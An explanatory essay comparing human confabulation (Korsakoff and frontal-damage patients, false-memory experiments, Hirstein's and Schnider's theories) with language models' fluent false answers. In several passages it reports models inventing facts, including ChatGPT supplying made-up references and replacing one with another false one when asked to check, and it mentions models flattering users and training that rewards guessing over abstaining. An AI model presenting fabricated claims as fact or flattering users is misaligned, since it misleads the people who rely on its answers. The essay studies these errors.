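# Generating plausible content and checking it, in people and in language models

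## What generating, checking and confabulating mean

Confabulation means making false or ungrounded statements without intending to deceive and without being aware that they lack grounds. The philosopher Hirstein, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2009 volume on confabulation, traces the term to German neurologists of the early 1900s, who used it for the false memories of patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe amnesia seen mostly in heavy drinkers. Researchers later extended it to patients who deny that they are paralysed or blind, and to healthy people who misreport their own past. Since about 2023, many writers have also applied it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which sometimes give fluent but false answers.

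One Monday, a nurse at a home for the elderly in Cologne asked Mr. K., a 73-year-old with Alzheimer's disease, about his weekend. He said he and his wife had flown to Hungary and had a wonderful time. His wife had died five years before, and he had not left the home in months. The speech therapist who reports the case in Scientific American's *Is Your Brain Lying to You?* thinks he was more likely confabulating than trying to impress the nurse.

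In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date on each of three attempts (3 July, 15 June and 1 January). All were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn. They ran the test in May 2025, so it illustrates a type of error but is little evidence of how often current systems make it.

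In both cases the answer has the right form for the question. The nurse heard about a weekend trip, and the researchers got a day and a month. Generation is producing a candidate that has the right form, whether it is a memory, an explanation, an answer, a proof or a design. Verification, or checking, is deciding whether a candidate is correct. The verifier is whatever decides, which can be a person, a program, an experiment, or the same mind or model that produced the candidate.

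A statement is plausible if it fits what is usual or expected, whether or not it is true. Kalai and colleagues divide a set X of plausible strings of text into valid strings V and errors E, so that X = V ∪ E. A generator draws a string from X. A verifier receives a string and classifies it as belonging to V or not. Kalai's real birthday and the false date 3 July both belong to X, and their form doesn't show which is valid.

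Listeners have the same difficulty with patients. According to *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, most confabulations are habits and repeated events that the patient mistakes for a particular episode, and a listener who does not know the patient's circumstances cannot tell them from true memories. One patient, MG, told the radiologist while waiting for a brain scan that he had only come to the hospital to accompany a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

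A confabulation can happen to be true. Hirstein gives the example of a Korsakoff patient who names the wrong weekday four times and then says "Tuesday" on a Tuesday. The fifth answer is correct but has no better grounds than the others. The same would apply to a model that guessed Kalai's birthday correctly. A false statement is also not always a confabulation. Someone who repeats an error from a reference book is misinformed, and the psychiatry researchers de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, treat a model that repeats an error from its training data in the same way. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* makes this distinction part of a narrower technical definition, in which a model confabulates when its claims are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random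 seed. For example, a model given identical instructions to name the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the correct variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one.

### The dispute over the words

Engineers usually call a plausible falsehood from a model a "hallucination", which in people means perceiving something that isn't there. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of the term, found no consistent definition. In machine translation the word could mean fluent but irrelevant output, and in summarisation it meant content at odds with the source document.

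Several clinicians think "hallucination" is the wrong word. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) point out in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that a hallucination is a sensory experience, and that language models have none. A model making things up is closer to a confabulating patient rebuilding a past event from general knowledge, expectation and context. Emsley (2023), in *ChatGPT*, an editorial for the journal *Schizophrenia*, also calls "hallucination" a misnomer. He prefers "fabrications and falsifications", terms used for research misconduct, but accepts "confabulations" if one assumes there is no malice. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023) argue in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"* that the term stigmatises people who do hallucinate, and suggest "AI misinformation" instead. NIST, the US standards institute, lists "confabulation" among twelve risks of generative AI in its *Artificial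 Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), and defines it as confidently stated but erroneous or false content.

De Boer and colleagues use "confabulation" for text models but keep "hallucination" for speech recognition, where the error at least concerns an incoming signal. Speech recognition programs turn sound into text and sometimes transcribe words that nobody spoke.

Critics object that both words name human disorders, and a language model isn't ill. Even *Confabulation* (2024), a computer-science paper that gives reasons for preferring the newer term, describes the two as "anthropomorphizing analogies borrowed from psychiatry". In *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject all the mental metaphors proposed so far, including "bullshit", which Hicks, Humphries and Slater had suggested because models are indifferent to the truth of their outputs. Psychological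 labels may also cause practical problems. According to *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025), they hide the mechanism and can lead engineers to try psychological remedies, such as treating a model's flattery of its users with prompts about self-assertion.

The objection is largely right. A confabulating patient believes his story, but nobody has shown that a model believes anything. Something has also gone wrong in the patient's brain, whereas NIST describes model confabulations as a natural result of how these systems are designed. NIST's footnote on the dangers of human-sounding language lists "hallucination" and "fabrication" but omits "confabulation", though that word comes from neurology. Smith and colleagues reply that they chose the term for accuracy and do not mean to credit models with human traits. Yet they then liken models to a left brain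 hemisphere that has lost the restraint of the right, which is the sort of inference the critics fear. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the proposed alternatives bring metaphors of their own, so changing the label will not settle the matter. The term is defensible in the limited sense that de Boer and colleagues allow, in which models and patients both visibly fill gaps with coherent material but do so through different mechanisms. In that sense, a model's confabulation is a fluent false statement that the system has no grounds for.

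### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

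p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Low values favor the most probable tokens, and high values give more variety and more errors. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce 3 July on one attempt and 15 June on the next.

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text. At each position it assigns a probability to the token that came next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise that probability. The standard penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token and the logarithm is natural. The penalty is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Over the whole corpus, the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in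 text.

This score rewards a good estimate of what people would write next, which is plausibility in the sense defined above. It involves no comparison with the world outside the text. Plausibility and truth often coincide. "Paris" follows "the capital of France is" in nearly every document, so the likely continuation is also the true one. They differ when the corpus shows what form an answer takes but not what its content is. Suppose a sentence states the birthday of a person whom the training text never mentioned. The training text gives the model grounds to predict a date, but not any particular date. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 days, the penalty is about 5.9. If it puts 90 per cent on one date and divides the rest among the others, the average penalty rises to about 8.2. Pretraining therefore favours the even spread, which accurately reflects the model's lack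 of information. The draw then picks one date from the spread, and the reader sees only that date. Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into a proof that models of this type must make some errors.

Sources disagree about why language models confabulate. NIST and *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* attribute it to next-token prediction. Kalai and colleagues attribute it to the training target, which is to match the distribution of text. Their analysis covers any model trained this way, whatever order the words come in, and they observe that people also produce one word at a time when they speak.

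Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In one common method, people compare alternative answers, and further training makes the preferred ones more probable. This can reduce falsehoods, such as repeated conspiracy theories and popular misconceptions, and can teach the model to abstain, which means saying something like "I don't know" instead of answering. It does not add a separate store of facts for the model to consult before each reply. DeepSeek-V3 had been through both stages when it produced the three birthdays, and the prompt had explicitly allowed it to abstain.

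### Internal and external checks

An internal check uses only information already in the mind or model that generated the content, while an external check uses something independent of it, such as a record, a calculation, an experiment or another person.

Internal checking can show that at least two of the three birthdays are wrong, because a person has only one. This requires no knowledge of Kalai, but establishing that all three are wrong takes a record or Kalai himself. If the model had given 3 July every time, comparing its answers would not have revealed the error.

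*Confabulation*, a chapter by Moscovitch, the neuropsychologist who described the condition as "honest lying", reports an interview in which both an internal and an external check were available. HW, a 61-year-old man with frontal brain damage, said that he had been married for four months and had four children, the eldest aged 32. His internal check worked, in that he saw the conflict himself and laughed at it, but when the interviewer pressed him, he explained it with another falsehood, that he and his wife had adopted the children. The interviewer then told him that according to his record he had been married for over 30 years. HW did not find that more reasonable, and an external check corrects a belief only if the person accepts the result.

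An internal check finds nothing wrong with stories more coherent than HW's. Moscovitch notes that clinicians identify such stories as confabulations only by consulting friends and relatives, or by comparing what the patient has said on different occasions.

Emsley had a similar experience with ChatGPT in 2023. He asked for literature on antipsychotic treatment and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and received five references. He then searched for them in PubMed, an index of medical papers. The first was a real study that did not focus on the thalamus, and he could not trace three of the other four. When he told ChatGPT to check one of the incorrect references, it apologized and gave a new one, which was also incorrect. A third attempt failed too. By searching PubMed, he could find within minutes errors that ChatGPT could not correct on its own. Many newer systems consult outside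 sources by retrieving documents before they answer. De Boer and colleagues compare this to the reality testing that therapists teach to patients who hallucinate.

### Three readings of one claim

The claim that confabulation is a defining feature of intelligence can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

It may mean that every output is a construction, including the true ones. In Moscovitch's account, remembering is often reconstructive in healthy people too, and a language model generates "Paris" by the same procedure that generates a wrong birthday. This claim is about how outputs are produced and leaves open how often they are false. A mind could construct all its memories and get nearly all of them right. On this reading, the word "confabulation" also no longer makes its usual distinction between Mr. K.'s confabulated trip to Hungary and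 a trip he really took.

A different claim is that any intelligent system must sometimes produce falsehoods. This claim needs conditions, because a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, as Kalai and colleagues point out. Such a model is useless, and the claim is interesting only if the system has to answer questions beyond what it has stored. The argument then depends on how often the system may abstain.

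Producing falsehoods is not in itself a sign of intelligence, since a stopped clock is wrong most of the day. Defenders of the boldest reading, which taken literally says that it is, need to show that some inventions have a value that mere error lacks. The history of the word "hallucination" offers a precedent. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* reports that the word was first used in generative modelling for a desirable ability, that of a program to turn a low-resolution picture of a face into a sharp one by supplying detail that the input lacked. Some writers use "productive hallucination" for content of this sort, which is unfounded when the system generates it and useful once someone has tested it, so that its value depends on the test as much as on the invention.

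Four views have serious support, and they explain Mr. K. and the birthday dates differently. According to the view that confabulation is how all minds work, both cases show the ordinary process of construction running where the facts are missing. Those who see a failure of checking hold that invention does little harm while something rejects the bad candidates, and that confabulation begins when this control breaks down or was never there. On the statistical view, a false answer is a guess, which training and testing encourage whenever a guess can earn credit and "I don't know" earns none. Some researchers hold that intelligence consists of generating candidates and selecting among them, so that unfounded candidates are its raw material and a confabulation is one that was not rejected.

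## The view that confabulation is how all minds work

Some researchers hold that people construct true and false memories by the same process, and that chatbots likewise produce right and wrong answers by a single process. The best known of these researchers is Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. He made the argument in an episode of the podcast StarTalk, *The Origins of Artificial Intelligence with Geoffrey Hinton* (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026).

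According to Hinton, experience changes the strengths of the connections between neurons, and remembering an event means constructing it from those strengths rather than retrieving a stored copy. A few hours after an event, the result is usually close to what happened. After several years it still seems plausible to the person, but some details are wrong, and the person may be just as sure of those as of the right ones. In Hinton's account, a chatbot does much the same. Training sets its connection strengths, and it makes up an answer from them when a user asks about an event. He concluded that confabulation makes chatbots "much more like people, not less like people". He had made the same comparison in an earlier talk in Toronto. The cognitive scientist Marcus transcribes that comparison in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument* in order to reject it.

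Hinton overstated one step of his argument when he said that chatbots don't store strings of words. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that ChatGPT could be made to output long passages of its training text word for word. His argument still holds, because a model produces a memorised passage token by token from the same connection strengths it uses for other text, much as a person recites a poem.

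In December 2023, Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote of large language models (LLMs) that "in some sense, hallucination is all LLMs do", in a post that Willison (2023) reproduces. He called the models dream machines. In his account, a prompt starts a dream, which the model bases on its hazy recollection of its training documents, and the result is usually useful. People say "hallucination" only when the result is false, although the model produces it in the same way. The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy* quotes his contrast with a search engine, which does not dream at all. Because a search engine can return only what already exists, it has what Karpathy called a creativity problem.

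Karpathy's claim holds for language models because they generate every answer through a series of draws from a probability distribution. Extending the claim to people requires evidence, which psychologists have been collecting for about a century.

### Evidence that people construct their memories

The classic demonstration is in *Remembering* (1932), by the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett. He gave English readers a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts". In it, a young man joins a war party, is wounded but feels no pain, and hears that his companions are ghosts. He goes home and dies at sunrise, when something black comes out of his mouth. Twenty people read the story twice and wrote it down about 15 minutes later, then again after days, months or, for some, years.

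Their versions became shorter and more conventional. Canoes turned into boats and seal hunting into fishing, and many people dropped the ghosts or explained them away. The black thing became foam at the mouth, or the man's departing soul. Bartlett concluded that people rebuild a story from a general impression of it and from a schema, his term for their expectations about how such things go.

Bartlett reported examples rather than error rates, and he didn't press his readers to be accurate. Gauld and Stephenson did press for accuracy in *Some Experiments Relating to Bartlett's Theory of Remembering* (1967), and people made fewer errors, so some of Bartlett's readers may have been knowingly filling gaps. But in *Can Bartlett's Repeated Reproduction Experiments Be Replicated?* (1999), Bergman and Roediger tested people after 15 minutes, a week and six months, and they too found that distortions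 grew with time.

Hinton's own example is the testimony of John Dean, the former White House counsel. In June 1973 Dean gave the Senate committee investigating the Watergate break-in a 245-page statement about his meetings with President Nixon and others. It was so detailed that reporters called him a human tape recorder. Nixon had been taping his conversations, which gave the psychologist Ulric Neisser a rare chance to check someone's memory against a record. In *John Dean's Memory* (1981), he compared Dean's accounts of two meetings with the transcripts.

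Dean testified that at the start of the meeting on 15 September 1972 Nixon asked him to sit down and said that Haldeman, the chief of staff, had kept him posted. According to Dean, Nixon then praised his work and was pleased that the case had stopped with Liddy, one of the organisers of the break-in. Dean remembered replying that he could not take the credit. Neisser found that hardly any of this exchange took place. Nixon praised Dean later in the conversation, using different words. Dean's account of the meeting on 21 March 1973, at which he warned Nixon of a cancer on the presidency, was more accurate, probably because he had prepared those remarks. But he placed that day's discussion of raising a million dollars for the burglars in a meeting eight days earlier.

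Neisser did not think Dean was lying. Dean was right that there was a cover-up and that Nixon knew about it, and he had turned what he learned over many conversations into particular scenes. He also tended to exaggerate his own part. The case supports Hinton's claim that a sincere and confident witness can construct a conversation. But it involves only one man and two meetings, and Dean had strong reasons to care how he appeared.

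Laboratory studies have measured how often people remember things that didn't happen. For *Creating False Memories* (1995), Roediger and McDermott read students lists of words, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", that were all associated with one word missing from the list, in this case "sleep". In the first experiment, 36 students heard six lists of 12 words and wrote down what they remembered after each one. They were told not to guess. They recalled about 65 per cent of the words they had heard, and on 40 per cent of the lists they also wrote down the missing word.

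The second experiment used 30 students and lists of 15 words, and the rate of false recall rose to 55 per cent. The students then took a recognition test, in which they judged whether they had heard each word. For lists they had already tried to recall, they accepted 79 per cent of the words they had heard and 81 per cent of the missing ones. They also said whether they remembered hearing a word or only knew that it had been on the list. They claimed to remember 58 per cent of the missing words and 57 per cent of the real ones. Hinton's point about confidence holds here, because the students' sense of remembering did not distinguish the words they had heard from the missing ones.

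These rates are high partly because Roediger and McDermott chose lists that were likely to produce the error, so the rates do not show how often memory fails in daily life. Hinton said in the interview that people confabulate all the time, then joked that he had just made that up. The students' false memories followed the meaning of the lists they had heard. They accepted only 11 per cent of ordinary words from lists they had not heard.

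In *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Constructive Memory* (2007), Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis suggest that memory might work like this because people also use it to imagine future events, which planning requires. The future seldom repeats the past exactly, so stored pieces of experience that can be recombined are more useful for imagining a new event than a complete recording of each past one. Because memory is recombined in the same way, people sometimes put the wrong pieces together and mistake the result for a memory.

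Brain scans fit this proposal. In *Remembering the Past and Imagining the Future* (2007), Addis, Wong and Schacter showed cue words to people in a scanner and asked them either to recall a past event or to imagine a future one. While participants were adding details to an event they had in mind, the two tasks activated many of the same regions, including part of the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of events.

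Studies of patients are less consistent. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues reported in *Patients with Hippocampal Amnesia Cannot Imagine New Experiences* (2007) that four of five patients with hippocampal damage gave fragmented descriptions when they tried to imagine scenes such as lying on a beach. Squire, van der Horst and colleagues found in *Role of the Hippocampus in Remembering the Past and Imagining the Future* (2010) that other patients with such damage imagined future events normally. Memory and imagination clearly overlap in the brain, but how far imagination depends on the hippocampus remains uncertain.

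If false memories are a by-product of a working system, damage to that system should reduce some of them. *The Neuropsychology of Memory Illusions* (Schacter, Verfaellie and Pradere, 1996) reports such a reduction in patients with amnesia. After studying the same kind of word lists, the patients wrongly recognized fewer of the missing words than healthy people did. They remembered less of what each list was about, so they had less from which to construct the error.

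### Cogent confabulation

Hecht-Nielsen, an engineer at the University of California, San Diego, went further than the memory researchers. In *Confabulation Theory* (2007) he proposed that confabulation is the only information-processing operation in thought. In his theory the cortex and the thalamus form about 4,000 modules. Each module describes one attribute, such as a colour or a name, by activating one of many symbols. Links form between symbols that meaningfully occur together. For example, someone who looks at a red apple while thinking of its name strengthens a link between the colour and the word. Later, active symbols send excitation along their links to another module, where the symbol that receives the most excitation wins, a process that can take less than a tenth of a second. Hecht-Nielsen calls this competition confabulation and the winning symbol its conclusion.

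The winner is supposed to be the conclusion with the greatest "cogency", which is the probability of the assumed facts given that conclusion. For facts α and β, the rule is to choose the conclusion ε that maximises

p(α, β | ε)

A brain could not store a probability for every combination of facts. The theory therefore approximates cogency by multiplying terms for single facts, which individual links can represent:

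p(α | ε) · p(β | ε)

The cogency rule differs from choosing the conclusion most likely to be true because it leaves out p(ε), the conclusion's probability before anyone considers the facts. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a conclusion given the facts is proportional to its cogency multiplied by p(ε).

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. A lake has 99 ducks and one swan, and someone glimpses a bird that looks white and long-necked. Suppose a swan looks white 90 per cent of the time and long-necked 90 per cent of the time, while a duck looks white 20 per cent of the time and long-necked 10 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the two features are independent for each kind of bird.

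| Conclusion | p(white \| ε) | p(long neck \| ε) | Cogency | p(ε) | Cogency × p(ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swan | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.0081 |
| Duck | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.0198 |

The cogency rule selects "swan", because 0.81 is far greater than 0.02. But ducks are so common on this lake that the probability of a swan is only 0.0081 / (0.0081 + 0.0198), or about 29 per cent, so the conclusion that best explains the facts is probably false. With ten swans and 90 ducks, the probability would be about 82 per cent, and the two rules would agree. When only one conclusion is compatible with the facts, the cogency rule selects it, which is why Hecht-Nielsen presented the rule as a generalisation of deductive logic.

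In this theory, every conclusion is a "confabulation", even a correct one. The theory also includes a form of internal checking. Thinking usually involves many modules at once, and as each module narrows its list of candidates, it affects the lists of the others. Hecht-Nielsen described this as a chance to cross-check candidates so that the final conclusions are consistent with one another.

There is little direct evidence that brains follow the rule. In the book's introduction, Hecht-Nielsen called the theory concrete enough to be falsifiable, but according to the publisher's summary it is "probably not yet scientifically testable". The book instead offers technological experiments, which can show that the rule is useful in a machine, but that is weak evidence about how people think.

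### Perception as controlled hallucination

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Being You* (2021), and the philosopher Andy Clark, in *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016), apply a similar idea to perception. On their account, the brain constantly predicts the signals its senses will deliver. It uses the difference between the predicted and actual signals, called the prediction error, to revise its predictions. In this view, people experience the brain's best current prediction. Seth calls this a "controlled hallucination", a phrase others used before him.

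In a simple version, the revision works as follows:

new estimate = prediction + w × (signal − prediction)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how reliable the signal is compared with the prediction. Suppose someone reaching for a cup expects it to be 30 cm away, while the signal from the eyes indicates 40 cm. If the signal is four times as reliable as the prediction, w is 0.8 and the new estimate is 38 cm. If poor light makes the signal only a quarter as reliable as the prediction, w is 0.2 and the estimate is 32 cm. With the eyes shut and no other signal, w is 0 and the estimate stays at 30 cm wherever the cup is.

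Powers, Mathys and Corlett tested a consequence of this account in *Pavlovian Conditioning–Induced Hallucinations Result from Overweighting of Perceptual Priors* (2017). They repeatedly played a faint tone while showing a visual pattern. Participants then sometimes reported hearing the tone when only the pattern appeared. People who hear voices in daily life did this more often, and a mathematical model of their responses suggested that they gave more weight to expectation. The experiment is good evidence that expectation can produce an experience without a matching signal, but weaker evidence for the general theory, because a brain could use expectations this way even if not all perception is prediction.

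### Storytelling in model output

In their 2024 computer-science paper *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues looked for a resemblance between people and models in the text itself. When people lack information, they often fill the gap with a coherent story, and the researchers defend model confabulations as a product of the same "narrative impulse". They trained a classifier to distinguish stories from other text, using Reddit posts that experts had labelled. A text's narrativity score was the probability the classifier gave that it was a story. They then scored replies from three existing collections of dialogue.

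| Collection | Source of the hallucinated replies | Mean score, hallucinated | Mean score, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models, such as GPT-2 | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

Hallucinated replies scored higher in all three collections, but the difference was smallest in HaluEval, the one that consisted of ChatGPT's output. There it was 0.017, about a ninth of a standard deviation. In FaithDial it was more than half a standard deviation, but people had written those replies. FaithDial also defined "hallucination" as information that a supplied document did not support, so the label could apply to a true personal anecdote. HaluEval was built by instructing ChatGPT to write false replies and keeping convincing ones, so it does not record errors that a model makes while trying to answer.

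Sui and colleagues also found that replies with higher narrativity scored as more coherent. The relation was statistically significant in a sample of about 65,000 but very weak, with a pseudo-R² of 0.004 (a measure of fit on which 0 means that narrativity doesn't help predict coherence). They did not claim that narrativity causes coherence, and they left for later work whether users benefit from such replies. The results come from models from 2023 and earlier, so they are weak evidence about the errors of current systems. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) continues the interest in possible uses, examining whether language models can "hallucinate for social good".

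### What follows from a shared mechanism

The evidence supports the claim that remembering is constructive, and language models construct their output by design. The evidence that all thought works this way is weaker. *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, argues that Hinton is wrong about people rather than about chatbots, because he does not separate association from logical reasoning. The blogger admits to a shallow kind of "autocomplete" when answering familiar questions. Someone working through a proof may also find the next step by association, but that step has to follow logically from the earlier ones, however natural it feels.

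Construction alone does not make errors inevitable. A calculator constructs the product of 17 and 24 rather than looking it up, and it gets 408 every time. Errors can also occur without construction, as when a filing cabinet contains a false document.

A better argument for inevitable error starts from lost information. Suppose two lists, one with the word "sleep" and one without, leave exactly the same trace in a person's memory. Anyone who relies on that trace to give a definite answer about "sleep" must be wrong about one of the lists. Such errors come from keeping too little detail and answering anyway, and the person can avoid them by saying "I'm not sure". Roediger and McDermott's students were free to leave the missing word out, but many included it because they did not notice they were guessing.

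The further claim that confabulation is a sign of intelligence gets some support from the amnesic patients, who made fewer false recognitions because they had kept less of the lists' meaning. But the sign of intelligence is the fit between the word and the list, which the words that students recalled correctly also have. Falsely recalling "sleep" shows a grasp of what the list was about, while falsely recalling "carburettor" does not, although both are errors. Schacter and Addis likewise treat memory errors as a drawback of a useful ability. The ability does not require anyone to be deceived, because a person who imagines next week's holiday usually knows that it has not happened.

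The phrase "controlled hallucination" also covers more than generation. In the example of the cup, the control is the correction of the prediction by the signal from the eyes. If the brain gives that signal no weight, its estimate can be wrong by any amount. Real documents correct a language model's predictions in a comparable way during pretraining, but when the finished model generates text without outside sources, no signal from the world corrects a false token. Karpathy's comparison with dreaming fits this case better than a comparison with perception.

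Both Karpathy and Hinton see a role for checking. The Decoder reports that Karpathy distinguished language models from the assistants built on them, and that he considered hallucination a problem in assistants. He suggested remedies that included retrieving documents, comparing several answers to find inconsistencies, and using tools. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said that a system able to reason can find conflicts among its own beliefs and revise them without new data. He also praised physics because, unlike philosophy, it has experiments that can settle a disagreement and expose a theory that sounds good but is wrong.

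The shared mechanism therefore explains only part of Mr. K.'s case. The nurse who asked about his weekend presumably constructed her own memories of the weekend too. Construction explains how he could describe a trip to Hungary so fluently, but not why he failed to notice that his wife had been dead for five years.

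## The view that confabulation is a failure of checking

Memory loss alone does not make people confabulate. Many patients with severe amnesia simply say that they cannot remember. Clinicians noticed this more than a century ago and looked for what else patients like Mr. K. had lost. Many researchers now think these patients have lost a check that, in healthy people, rejects false or outdated memories before they influence speech or action.

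### Patients who confabulate

The Geneva neurologist Schnider describes several patients in *Spontaneous Confabulation and the Adaptation of Thought to Ongoing Reality* (2003). A 58-year-old woman in hospital believed she was at home and had to feed her baby, who was by then over 30. A tax accountant walked out of the hospital because he thought a taxi was waiting to take him to a meeting with the county's financial director. Another patient, in Berne, insisted he was in Bordeaux. He agreed that the view from the window did not look like Bordeaux, but said he was not crazy and knew where he was.

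The woman had a ruptured aneurysm (a bulge in the wall of a blood vessel) on the anterior communicating artery, which links the two arteries that supply the front of the brain. A head injury had destroyed much of the accountant's orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eyes. A lack of thiamine (vitamin B1) causes Korsakoff's syndrome, which mainly affects structures deep in the brain. Schnider suggests that its confabulations may come from damage to a part of the thalamus that relays signals to the frontal lobes.

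*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of brain damage, adds a possible early case of confabulation. Phineas Gage was a railway foreman who survived an iron rod passing through the front of his brain in 1848. His mother said that he entertained his nephews and nieces with stories of adventures that had never happened. This is weak evidence, since people with healthy brains also make up stories to entertain children.

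Clinicians distinguish provoked confabulations, which a question or memory test elicits, from spontaneous ones, which patients produce without prompting. According to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, the distinction goes back to the neurologist Bonhoeffer in 1901, and Kopelman later revised the terms. Schnider uses stricter criteria, counting patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they confabulate without an external trigger, seem convinced of what they say, and occasionally act on it, as the accountant did.

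Schnider measured provoked confabulation by counting the false words that patients added when they recalled a list. Some patients confabulated in this way but not spontaneously, and others only spontaneously. Patients who added more false words also tended to recall more of the correct ones, so he regards provoked confabulation as a side effect of retrieving more. It is more like the false recall of Roediger and McDermott's students than like the accountant's imaginary taxi. Mr. K.'s account of his trip to Hungary was a provoked confabulation, because he gave it in answer to a nurse's question.

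Confabulating patients keep some ability to recognise that they have no answer. To test the old explanation that they invent answers to hide gaps in their memory, Schnider and his colleagues asked about things that do not exist, with questions such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a waterknube?" Confabulating patients were no more inclined to answer than other amnesic patients. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* reports a similar result for questions such as "What did you do on March 13, 1985?", to which healthy people also reply that they don't know. Embarrassment may still explain some provoked confabulations, as Schnider later accepted.

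### Hirstein's two-phase theory

Hirstein (2009), in *What is confabulation?*, proposes that confabulation requires two failures. First, a memory or perceptual system breaks down and produces a false response. Then the brain's executive processes, which check and correct such responses, fail to reject it. Someone with only the faulty memory would notice the problem and seek help. They might still make up a memory, as everyone sometimes does, but would eventually realise it.

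Hirstein's definition follows the theory. A person confabulates in making a claim if and only if six conditions hold:

1. The person makes the claim, whether in words or by other means such as pointing or drawing.
2. The person believes it.
3. The thought behind the claim is ill-grounded.
4. The person does not know this.
5. The person should know it.
6. The person is confident of the claim.

The third condition corresponds to the faulty memory or perception, and the fourth to the failed check. Hirstein explains the fifth by saying that the person would not make the claim if her executive processes were working properly. HW, the man who said he had been married for four months and had four grown children, appears to meet all six. He could see that his story was strange, but he said yes when the interviewer asked whether he really believed it.

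The theory extends beyond memory. In Anton's syndrome, people who are at least partly blind insist that they can see. Damage at the back of the brain causes the blindness, and on Hirstein's account frontal damage prevents them from discovering it. Patients with Capgras syndrome believe that an impostor has replaced someone they know, and may explain that a relative paid the impostor to look after them. Hirstein also includes split-brain patients, who give reasons for actions whose real cause they cannot know. Because many of these patients are otherwise of sound mind, he suggests that the brain may have several monitors, each checking certain kinds of information, and no general monitor.

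The most direct support comes from amnesic patients with damage only to posterior memory areas, such as the hippocampus. They have the faulty memory that Hirstein's theory requires, but their frontal lobes are intact. They freely admit that they cannot remember, and they are not prone to confabulation. The amount of memory a patient has lost is also a poor guide to whether they will confabulate. In Schnider's studies, all the confabulating patients failed common memory tests, but a simple recognition task showed that some of them could store new information normally.

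Part of Hirstein's theory is true by his own definition of confabulation, however. If people confabulate only when properly working executive processes would have stopped them, then every confabulation involves a failed check, whatever happens in the brain. The theory needs independent evidence, such as a measurable process that fails in confabulating patients and works in others. But Schnider found that standard tests of executive function, such as planning and selective attention, did not distinguish spontaneous confabulators from equally amnesic patients who did not confabulate. Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation bridge between neurology and psychiatry* reports that several investigators have doubted whether frontal damage is essential. Others responded with a "dual-lesion" hypothesis, which requires both frontal damage and amnesia.

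### Schnider's reality filter

Schnider looked for a narrower check. His patients' stories could almost always be traced to real events, as with the woman who had once had a baby to feed, so he asked whether the patients had lost the ability to sense when a memory does not concern the present.

His test uses a long series of pictures, some of them repeated. In the first run, people say "yes" to any picture they have already seen and "no" to the rest. The researchers then show the same pictures in a different order, asking people to forget the first run and report only repetitions within the new one. Every picture is now familiar, so people can no longer rely on familiarity to answer.

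| | First appearance in the run | Repetition within the run |
|---|---|---|
| First run | Unfamiliar, correct answer "no" | Familiar, correct answer "yes" |
| Later runs | Familiar from an earlier run, correct answer "no" | Familiar, correct answer "yes" |

A 1996 study tested people twice, an hour apart. Healthy people and amnesic patients who did not confabulate did about as well the second time as the first. Every spontaneous confabulator had a larger increase in false "yes" answers than anyone in the other two groups.

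In 1999, Schnider and Ptak used a longer version of the task to distinguish between two explanations of confabulation. If confabulators recorded new experiences too weakly, they would miss more repetitions than other amnesic patients. If they failed to suppress old memories, they would say "yes" more and more often to pictures that had not yet appeared in the current run. The task had four runs, with breaks of 1, 5 and 30 minutes between them. Each run had 28 repetitions to detect and 52 opportunities for a false "yes". Both groups of patients missed a similar number of repetitions, but only the confabulators' false answers rose steeply from run to run, even after the 30-minute break.

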